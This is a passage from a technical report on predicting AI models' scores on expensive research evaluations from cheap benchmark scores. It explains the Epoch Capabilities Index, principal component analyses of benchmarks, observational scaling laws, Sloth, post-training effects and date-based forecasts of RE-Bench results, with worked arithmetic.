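| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2 | 42.1 | 82.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.2 | 39.8 | 83.7 | 33.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 35.6 | 61.2 | 25.1 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 78.5 | 43.2 | 74.1 | 26.5 | 40.3 |
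| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 19.9 | 17.0 | 26.2 | 24.3 |

Questions about setup plans and errors separate the models well. The question about faulty code has four options, and no model scored much above the 25% expected from guessing, so it adds mostly noise to the average.

GLM-4.5 is one of the best agents in the group, but its average is below that of Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. This is mainly because GLM-4.5 scored zero on writing the next command in long bug-fixing runs, where the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The marking requires an exact match, so GLM-4.5 may have failed on format. Without the two tasks that use these long runs, GLM-4.5's average rises to 48.1%, compared with 42.1% for Qwen3-8B (calculated here).

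According to Qin and colleagues, the new questions correlate much better with SWE-bench Verified than the general tests do, especially without the longest questions. Part of that agreement may come from shared material, because many of the bug-fixing questions use SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same collection of bugs as SWE-bench Verified. But a second set of 2,255 questions, about searching the web and writing reports, also correlates well with bug fixing, and shared material can't explain that. Qin and colleagues did not compare either set with a research evaluation.

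### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

An index averages out some of the luck and some of the specialised knowledge in each test. A plain average would be unfair, though, because models take different tests and some tests are harder than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with the method that became the ECI. It applies almost the same equation as the MMLU audit, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

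score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The fitting procedure estimates all three quantities together, so it can compare models that have no test in common. For example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and model X scores 50% on the easier one while model Y scores 50% on the harder one. Model Z scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, so its capability is one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's. The harder benchmark is therefore two units more difficult, and Y is two units more capable than X. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimizing the squared errors.

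A steep slope means a benchmark separates models only within a narrow range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML stays informative for much longer as models improve.

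Before fitting its index, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark has known errors, Epoch AI also adjusts the top of the scale. It uses each model's highest score across reasoning settings.

Epoch AI now reports 90% intervals for the index. It gave OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval is 5 points wide, and when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

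The ECI no longer includes only cheap scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, among them PostTrainBench, METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects. Using the ECI to predict PostTrainBench scores is therefore partly circular, and testing cheap scores alone would require removing every agentic benchmark from the index. Inconsistent scaffolds are also a problem. Ho and colleagues note that results from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model.

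### How well each predictor matched METR's time horizon

Ho and colleagues also tested how well capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon. They fitted a straight line on a random 60% of METR's models and checked it on the other 40%. They then repeated this with single benchmarks instead of the composite.

| Predictor | R-squared for the log time horizon |
|---|---|
| Composite capability | 0.85 |
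| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Negative |

FrontierMath had the highest R-squared, 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores. A 60/40 split leaves about four models to test the fit, and four points can lie close to a line by luck. Five other benchmarks also had a higher R-squared than the composite, but each of the six had at most 13 models, about half the number available for the composite.

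The negative R-squared for SWE-bench Verified is odd, because fixing bugs is much closer to METR's tasks than answering science questions. But R-squared can easily be negative when a line is fitted to only a few models, so this result isn't good evidence that coding tests are poor predictors. LiveBench, a broad test with regularly updated questions, also had a negative R-squared.

The split was random rather than by date, which made the test easier than real forecasting. The predictors and the horizon also rise with release date.

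The fitted line for the composite is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the exponent is 9.78 − 4.58, or 5.20, and the horizon is about 181. Claude Opus 4, at 2.26, has a horizon of about 43. The unit must be minutes, because 181 seconds would be far too short for GPT-5 and 181 hours far too long. A capability of 4.4 gives about 115,000, which is 11 weeks if the unit is minutes and 13 years if it is hours. Ho and colleagues forecast 17 weeks for that capability, which supports minutes.

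The next table compares the formula with the horizons METR had published by the time GPT-5 came out. Reasoning settings may differ between the two sources.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | Formula divided by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 92 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 80 | 0.5 |

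The formula ranks the models correctly, apart from a tie, but it gives GPT-5 a horizon 4.2 times as long as Opus 4's, compared with 1.7 times in METR's figures. Such errors are compatible with an R-squared of 0.85 because the horizons vary so much. The formula's horizon grows a hundredfold from Claude 2 to GPT-5, so an error of a factor of two lowers R-squared only a little.

A factor of two matters much more to someone comparing current models. It corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or about four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, so the formula can separate one generation of models from the next but can't reliably rank models within a generation.

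### Where the composite goes wrong

The residuals show whether the composite's errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted, on average, for 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25.

Some of the remaining error depends on who made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more effort into coding and Google DeepMind more into images.

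The time horizon errors fit the same pattern, since the formula's prediction was too low for Claude Opus 4 and too high for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 on CORE-Bench also fits, though the scaffold may have suited GPT-5 badly. A forecaster who has seen several Claude models beat predictions on agentic tasks could reasonably raise the forecast for the next Claude model.

Benchmark tuning can cause errors in the other direction. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Those models' ECI scores would then be too high as a guide to research ability, which might be one reason several open-weight models with good general scores did poorly on PostTrainBench.

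### Why the scores rise together

Principal component analysis is a way to find out how many separate abilities a set of scores contains. It looks for the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then looks for a second sum, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

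(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, their first principal component explains 93% of the variance in scores. It would still explain 25% if the tests were unrelated, so shares from small sets of tests look more impressive than they are.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and fills each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The science test GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, at 0.30, followed by the coding test Aider polyglot at 0.29. The machine learning test WeirdML has 0.26 and SWE-bench Verified 0.23. WeirdML's weight is close to GPQA Diamond's, which is an encouraging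 sign that scores on one could help predict scores on the other.

The second component is much weaker, only just larger than expected from random data. It gives positive weights to agentic tests, such as The Agent Company (office work, 0.42) and OSWorld (using a computer, 0.35), and negative weights to tests of video and visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 scores lowest. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". It may matter more for predicting research performance than its size suggests, because research evaluations are agentic too.

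Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once.

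Benchmark data look similar in the two worlds, but the advice for forecasters differs. In a deep world, almost any good test would work as a predictor, and it would keep working for new kinds of research task. In a contingent world, GPQA scores predict research scores only while developers improve science knowledge and research skills at similar rates. If a company started training its models heavily on machine learning experiments, their research scores could jump while their GPQA scores hardly moved. A forecast based on GPQA would then miss the kind of change an early warning is supposed to catch.

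The history of AI offers examples of both. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. AlphaGo, by contrast, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though such training might improve other skills too.

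Qin and colleagues' results add some support for the contingent view. GLM-4.5-Air and Llama 4 Scout are similar in size, but GLM scored 42% on the software engineering questions and Llama scored 35%. They attribute the gap to training data designed for agents, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five static benchmarks, a larger share than Epoch AI found, but from far fewer tests. On the four older tests whose correlations weakened over time, the share fell from 92% to 64%. This is only weak evidence that abilities are separating, because there were so few recent models and scores were near the maximum. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, found a share of about 66% across 591 models.

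Psychologists have argued over the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests happened to share some. Krakauer points out further reasons to expect a general factor in language models. They learn from overlapping collections of internet text, developers tune them to known benchmarks, and later models are better across tasks.

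Scores on static tests still correlated fairly well in Krakauer's data after adjusting for release date, so time isn't the only cause. But the remaining correlation could reflect differences in resources. A company with more money and computing power can train more separate skills than a poorer rival can in the same year, so its models would lead on most tests even if skill in one area didn't carry over to others.

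Epoch AI suggests a better test, checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for correlate with the general component. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the correlation look weaker than it is. Until someone runs such a test, forecasters are safer assuming that the link between cheap scores and research scores could change when training priorities do.

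### Are ECI points all the same size?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose, and that other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well.

The choice of curve affects the size of the gaps between models but not which model is ahead. On the ECI's curve, the step from a score of 50% to 99% is 4.6 times as large as the step from 50% to 73%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, another common choice in testing, it would be 3.8 times as large.

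According to the essay, the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. Its more serious objection is that the method assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores show only the models' order. People also design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the kind of benchmark they build could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

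This objection matters less for prediction than for measuring progress, because a predictor needs only a stable relationship with the target, not equal units. The regression on time horizons would work just as well on a stretched scale if the forecaster fitted a suitable curve. The objection does matter when someone extends a straight line beyond the models used to fit it, because whether the line stays straight depends partly on how Epoch AI built the scale.

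Ability can also be measured in human working time, a unit that doesn't come from the benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' successes and failures, then links that difficulty to the time people take, which avoids having to time people on every task. Time is a familiar unit, but equal additions of it don't represent equal gains in capability either. If they did, according to the essay, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

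### Using more than one number

If a single number misses the difference between Claude and GPT models, the obvious remedy is to use more than one. In a multi-axis version of the method, each model has several abilities and each benchmark gives them different weights:

score = σ(*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … − *D*).

A research evaluation might have a large weight on agentic skill and a smaller one on scientific knowledge. Two models with the same general capability could then get different forecasts.

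Paquin and Jain tried this on MMLU with one ability for STEM questions and one for the rest. Although the two abilities were almost identical, the statistical model with both predicted held-out answers better than the one with a single ability. They had about 14 million answers, while Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, or about seven per AI model. Ho and colleagues' method has to estimate around 250 numbers with a single ability, and would have to estimate about 900 with four (calculated here). If an AI model had only four scores, four abilities could fit almost any pattern in them. Very different sets of abilities could then explain the same data about equally well.

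A simpler option is to keep one scale but calculate scores from only the relevant tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the tests in that field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected for a model with a general score of 160.

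The software engineering score seems the natural choice for predicting machine learning engineering, and the gap between it and the general score could capture some of what Epoch AI calls Claudiness. But some of the scores are very noisy, because a model needs results on only two tests in the field to get one. Epoch AI also scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A forecaster can therefore use the scores to compare models, but not to tell whether software engineering is improving faster than mathematics or to predict when one field will pull ahead of another.

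## Fitting an observational scaling law

It is hard to estimate several abilities and their link to a research evaluation at once from only a few scores per model. A forecaster can instead extract a few abilities from cheap tests first, then fit a curve from those abilities to scores on an expensive evaluation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this with public data in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Their method extrapolated well from weak models to strong ones on static tasks. The evidence that it works for agents is much more limited, consisting of three predictions on tasks far shorter than machine learning research.

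### One set of capabilities for all model families

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The usual measure is compute, *C*, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. For a benchmark score between 0 and 1, a common form of the law is

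log-odds of the score ≈ β*f* × log *C* + α*f*,

where the log-odds are ln(score / (1 − score)) and *f* marks the model family, such as Llama 2. Each family needs its own β and α because developers use different data and training recipes. Falcon 180B, for instance, took almost three times as much compute as Qwen 72B but scored 8 points lower on MMLU. Most families have only three to five models, which is too few for a reliable line, and a law fitted to one family doesn't carry over to the next.

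Ruan and colleagues assume that all families share a small set of capabilities, *S*, and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Three equations express this:

1. static scores ≈ γ × *S*
2. *S* ≈ θ*f* × log *C* + ν*f*
3. log-odds of the target score ≈ β · *S* + α

In the first equation, each static score is a weighted sum of the capabilities. In the second, each capability increases linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a different line for each model family. In the third, the capabilities determine the target score. Substituting the second equation into the third gives the ordinary scaling law for a single family.

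Only the second equation depends on the model family. Two models with the same capabilities should therefore get the same target score, regardless of who made them or how much compute they took. This lets a forecaster pool models from many developers, including those such as GPT-4 whose training compute is undisclosed, because capabilities can be calculated from test scores alone.

### One prediction, step by step

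The first step is to build a table with a row for each model and a column for each static test. Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (coding), three tests of common sense, one of truthfulness and one multilingual test. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. They first filled each gap with an average, then repeatedly replaced it with the value implied by the first principal component until the values settled.

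Principal component analysis then reduces the eight columns to three components. The first accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and all three together account for about 97%. The first component is close to an average of all the tests. Ruan and colleagues interpret the second as reasoning, because it emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third as mainly programming.

In the third step, the forecaster fits a curve from the components to the target. Ruan and colleagues write it for the error *E*, which is 1 minus the score:

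*E* = *h* × σ(β · *S* + α), where σ is the same S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as in the ECI.

The same curve for scores, with the signs of β and α reversed, is

score = (1 − *h*) + *h* × σ(β · *S* + α).

The sigmoid σ keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The parameter *h*, which Ruan and colleagues restrict to between 0.8 and 1, sets the floor for predicted scores at 1 − *h*. In most of their fits, *h* was 1.

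An invented example with four tests shows the arithmetic. The first row gives a new model's scores minus the average scores of the models in the table.

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, relative to average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weights in component 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights in component 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights in component 3 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

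Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives components of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.07. Suppose a fit to older models gave β = (4, 2, 5), α = −3 and *h* = 1. The sum is 4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.07 − 3 = −0.25, and the predicted research score is σ(−0.25), or 44%.

An error in the sum changes the forecast most in the middle of the curve. If the sum were too low by 0.5, the correct prediction would be 56% instead of 44%. For a weak model with a sum of −4, the same error would mean a correct prediction of 2.9% instead of 1.8%. A fit based on weak models can therefore look precise and still give poor forecasts for stronger ones.

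The last step converts the result into equivalent training compute for a reference family. In the example, suppose the sum for models in that family follows the line 1.25 × log₁₀ *C* − 32. Setting this equal to −0.25 gives log₁₀ *C* = 25.4, so a model from the family would need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the new one. The conversion gives models from different families a common unit without changing the forecast. Ruan and colleagues use this unit for the horizontal axis of their graphs, with Llama 2 as the reference.

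One can also multiply out the components to get a weight for each original test, which here is 6.55 for coding, 1 each for knowledge and common sense, and −0.55 for mathematics. The mathematics weight is negative because the third component is coding minus mathematics and the fit gives that component a large coefficient. It doesn't mean that mathematical skill makes a model worse at research.

### Good extrapolation on static tasks

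Ruan and colleagues checked the second equation by plotting the components against compute. Within each family, the first component followed a straight line with an R-squared above 0.9. The second and third components usually followed a straight line too, but less closely.

To test the curve's predictions, Ruan and colleagues fitted it on the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. The targets included four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models mostly fail at them and larger ones suddenly succeed: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The arithmetic tasks were too easy to predict with this split, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

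The components predicted the stronger models' performance much better than training compute or parameter count did. Moving the dividing line between weak and strong models made little difference. On the emergent tasks, three components had a lower overall error than compute in seven of eight variations. But compute alone also gave reasonable predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and the components didn't match the trend exactly on a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet.

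Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new base models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with far more compute than any model in the original fit. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for GSM8K with plain prompts were somewhat off but still beat forecasts based on compute. This is a stronger test than randomly splitting existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the results.

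### The agent result rests on three predictions

To study agent performance, Ruan and colleagues used scores from the public leaderboards of two task collections, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The predictors were seven static tests, which did not include the multilingual one. All the models were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. Up to 27 models had scores on one or both benchmarks.

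The researchers held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Curves fitted to the remaining models closely predicted all three held-out scores, even though the best of those remaining models scored more than 10 points lower.

A correct forecast across such a gap is encouraging, but three test points are too few to establish a typical error, and two of them are for GPT-4. If GPT-4's score could plausibly have been anywhere in a 40-point range and a forecast within 5 points counts as accurate, a blind guess would be accurate about one time in four. The test also provides almost no evidence about ranking, because GPT-4 had the best score in the group on MMLU, HumanEval and most of the other static tests, so nearly any sensible rule would have put it first.

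Ruan and colleagues also chose to use three components partly because that number gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, including on held-out models. Each agent benchmark had only one or two held-out models, so this choice can make the predictions look more accurate than they are. The test also didn't predict later models from earlier ones, since GPT-4 is older than the Llama 2 chat models that were used to help fit the curve.

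The curve predicted less well in a harder version of the test, in which Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the AgentBench models. It followed the general trend but underestimated the stronger models. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a safety team that relies on the forecast as an early warning.

Testing the preregistered formulas for both agent benchmarks could have settled some of this, but the September follow-up covered only base models and reported no agent results. The formulas still show which static tests mattered. Each weight below is the change in the log-odds of the agent score when the static score rises from 0 to 1.

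| Static test | AgentBench | AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| ARC-C (common sense) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | −0.55 |

Coding has the largest weight on both benchmarks, and its effect on the predictions is increased by how much HumanEval scores differ between models. GPT-4 scored 87% on HumanEval and Llama 2 70B Chat scored 32%. This difference accounts for about three-fifths of the predicted AgentBench gap between them, by this report's calculation, which leaves out GSM8K.

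The other weights hardly agree. MMLU is almost as important as coding on AgentBench and irrelevant on AgentBoard, while GSM8K is the other way round. AgentBench and AgentBoard may need different skills. But strong models tend to do well on both MMLU and GSM8K, so weight can shift between them with little effect on the fit's accuracy, especially with so few models. Someone choosing a single predictor of agent performance in 2023 would have had good reason to pick HumanEval, but much less reason to prefer either MMLU or GSM8K over the other.

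The extrapolation was long in terms of equivalent compute. By the AgentBench formula, a Llama 2 chat model would need more than 100 times the training compute of the 70B version, the largest Meta released, to match GPT-4 (calculated here). That conversion uses a line fitted to only three models, the 7B, 13B and 70B versions.

These agent tasks also have little in common with machine learning research. In AgentBench, a model might run commands in an operating system, query a database, play a card game or find a product on a mock shopping site. AgentBoard has similar web tasks, along with text games and simulated household chores. Most tasks take a few to a few dozen steps, and none requires training a model. On MLE-bench, PaperBench and PostTrainBench, where runs can last many hours, models lost many points by stopping early or failing to recover from errors. Models have few chances to make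 such mistakes on short tasks, so the fact that static tests predict AgentBench scores doesn't show that they can predict persistence.

### Is the first component just model size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the method with factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test results. Principal component analysis has no term for error, so it treats quirks of a single test, such as confusing instructions or a strict answer format, as part of the models' capabilities. Factor analysis gives each test its own error term, so the shared factors include only what several tests have in common.

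Kearns also suspected that the first component is largely a proxy for model size. His data covered 4,395 models and 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variation, and in a typical fit its R-squared with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.53. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, is a factor analysis in which size influences each capability directly.

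To compare the methods, Kearns removed one group of questions at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a line from those capabilities to the removed group's scores for the lower-scoring 80% of models, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The errors below are on a log-odds scale.

| Predictor | Mean squared error on the top 20% | Error without "temporal sequences" |
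|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components (Ruan and colleagues' approach) | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model had a lower average error than the components and beat them on 12 of the 19 groups. If either were equally likely to win each group, the structured model would win at least 12 groups 18% of the time. Kearns also found no significant difference between them (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one group, "temporal sequences", which all three methods predicted badly. The last column, calculated for this report, excludes that group.

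The comparison with size is much clearer, because the components predicted better than parameter count on all 19 groups. They must therefore contain useful information beyond size. The first component partly reflects size, but this hardly matters for forecasting as long as larger models keep improving on the target. It would matter if a small, well-trained model matched a large one on static tests but lacked something that research tasks need. Every target in this study was a multiple-choice test, so the results can't show whether that happens.

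### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Ruan and colleagues' method needs static scores for the new model, so the model must already exist. A developer may want a forecast before paying for the training run. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict each capability, or "skill", from the number of parameters *s* and training tokens *t*:

skill = α*f* + β₁ log *s* + β₂ log *t* + β₃ (log *s* × log *t*).

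The slopes are the same for every family. Only the family's efficiency, α*f*, differs, and one small model is enough to estimate it. Size and data are separate terms, so a skill can depend more on one than on the other. In the fit, reasoning depended mainly on size, while knowledge depended strongly on both.

Sharing the slopes and skills leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. For 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a method that models each benchmark separately as a function of compute, with its own starting point for each family (calculated here from the published formulas).

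Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by giving it data from only the smallest model in a family and using it to predict the larger models' performance. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, including one that predicted principal components from compute. This doesn't show that Sloth is more accurate than Ruan and colleagues' original method, which would have used the larger models' actual static scores.

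Sloth is more useful to developers than to outsiders because it requires a model's size and training data, which companies rarely publish for their leading models. It was also difficult to fit to agent tasks. On AgentBench, Maia Polo and colleagues had to assume that all model families were equally efficient to avoid overfitting, which removed the feature that distinguishes one developer's models from another's.

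### Post-training can break the link

An observational scaling law assumes that models with the same static scores have the same target score. If models have many separate abilities, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, post-training can change either type of score without changing the other.

The largest study of these effects is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They estimated the scores developers can achieve with a given amount of training compute, rather than predicting a particular model's score. They combined about 5,000 models from public leaderboards with 2,400 that they tested themselves, and fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum so that a single suspicious result couldn't determine the curve. One fine-tuned version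 of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. An observational scaling law that used such a score as an input would forecast far too high.

On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, about 98% of newer models fell below the curve fitted to the previous period, as intended, give or take 2 percentage points. The curve for hard mathematics problems kept moving up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics between the earliest and latest models in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

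Base models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Much of the progress in mathematics therefore seems to come from post-training. If a formula fitted to older models uses a mathematics test as a predictor, it will overestimate newer models' research performance if that hasn't risen along with mathematics, and underestimate it if post-training has improved research skills that no static test captures. A forecaster can't tell which error the formula is making without running the research evaluation on at least some recent models.

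Other results suggest that post-training affects some capabilities more than others. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following in every family they compared, but had mixed effects on reasoning and knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that three components accounted for about 95% of the variation across their benchmarks, much as in Ruan and colleagues' data. Only the first component rose clearly with compute, and the other two may depend more on what developers choose to train. If so, forecasts that rely on those two components, such as the AgentBench formula's, would be hard to make from a company's computing budget alone.

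### Reasoning time needs its own curve

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses while answering. Ruan and colleagues studied a simple case, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fitted separate curves for GSM8K with and without it. Ten times as much Llama 2 training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3 without written reasoning and by almost 8 with it (both calculated here from the published formulas). The predictors' weights also changed, with MMLU's rising from 1.5 without reasoning to 5.0 with it.

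A forecaster can therefore handle a fixed amount of reasoning by treating each setting as a separate target. The gain from repeated attempts is also fairly predictable. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, it solves the problem at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would have a 57% chance over eight. Maia Polo and colleagues combined this formula with Sloth's skill estimates and accurately predicted how three unseen models would improve on mathematics problems with more attempts. A program can check the answers to those problems, but in open-ended research someone still has to pick out the best attempt.

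Today's reasoning models are harder to fit into this scheme, because developers train them to reason at length and their own output determines when the reasoning ends. More reasoning can also affect static and research scores differently. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse at high reasoning effort than at medium. If the higher setting raised its static scores, as one would normally expect, an observational scaling law would have predicted a higher PostTrainBench score. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only basic prompting and simple agent scaffolds, and they leave fine-tuning and using more computation at answer time to future work.

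### Fitting one to a research evaluation

None of these four studies has a research evaluation as its target, and cost is an obvious obstacle. The static scores are public, but someone has to run the research evaluation on enough models to fit the curve. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47 in their experiments on GSM8K. They picked whole families so that the chosen models' components would pin down the fit as tightly as possible, by minimising

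trace[*S*ᵀ*S* × (*S*ₘᵀ*S*ₘ)⁻¹],

where *S* holds the components of all the models and *S*ₘ those of the chosen ones. For a linear fit, this quantity is proportional to the expected prediction error. In practice it favours a varied group, including weak models, strong ones and coding specialists. Random selections did much worse, even with 20 models.

Testing twelve models on GSM8K is affordable. Starace and colleagues estimated that running and marking o1 on PaperBench would cost about $9,300, and at that price twelve models would cost about $112,000. Research scores are also noisier than GSM8K scores, so reaching the same accuracy would probably take more models or repeated runs.

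All the models would also need to use the same scaffold. The 17 models that ran CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent would be enough for a first attempt. But a curve fitted to them would predict scores only in CORE-Agent, because four Claude models ranked differently in Claude Code, and a formula whose only inputs are static scores can't produce both rankings.

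## Forecasting research scores for models not yet released

Observational scaling laws and Sloth need details of a particular model, which someone planning a year ahead doesn't have. Their forecast has to start from something known in advance, such as the date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts of this kind in February 2025, including for RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems. Their main forecasts were for January 2026, so some can now be compared with results, and the ones for lightly prepared agents look too low.

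### From a date to a research score in two steps

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the best score that any model would have reached by a given date. They began with a straight line from release date to a general score:

general score = *c* × date + *d*.

They fitted this line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the general score to the target:

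target score = σ(*e* × general score + *f*).

For the curve they used all the available models, on the assumption that the best ones follow the same relationship as the rest.

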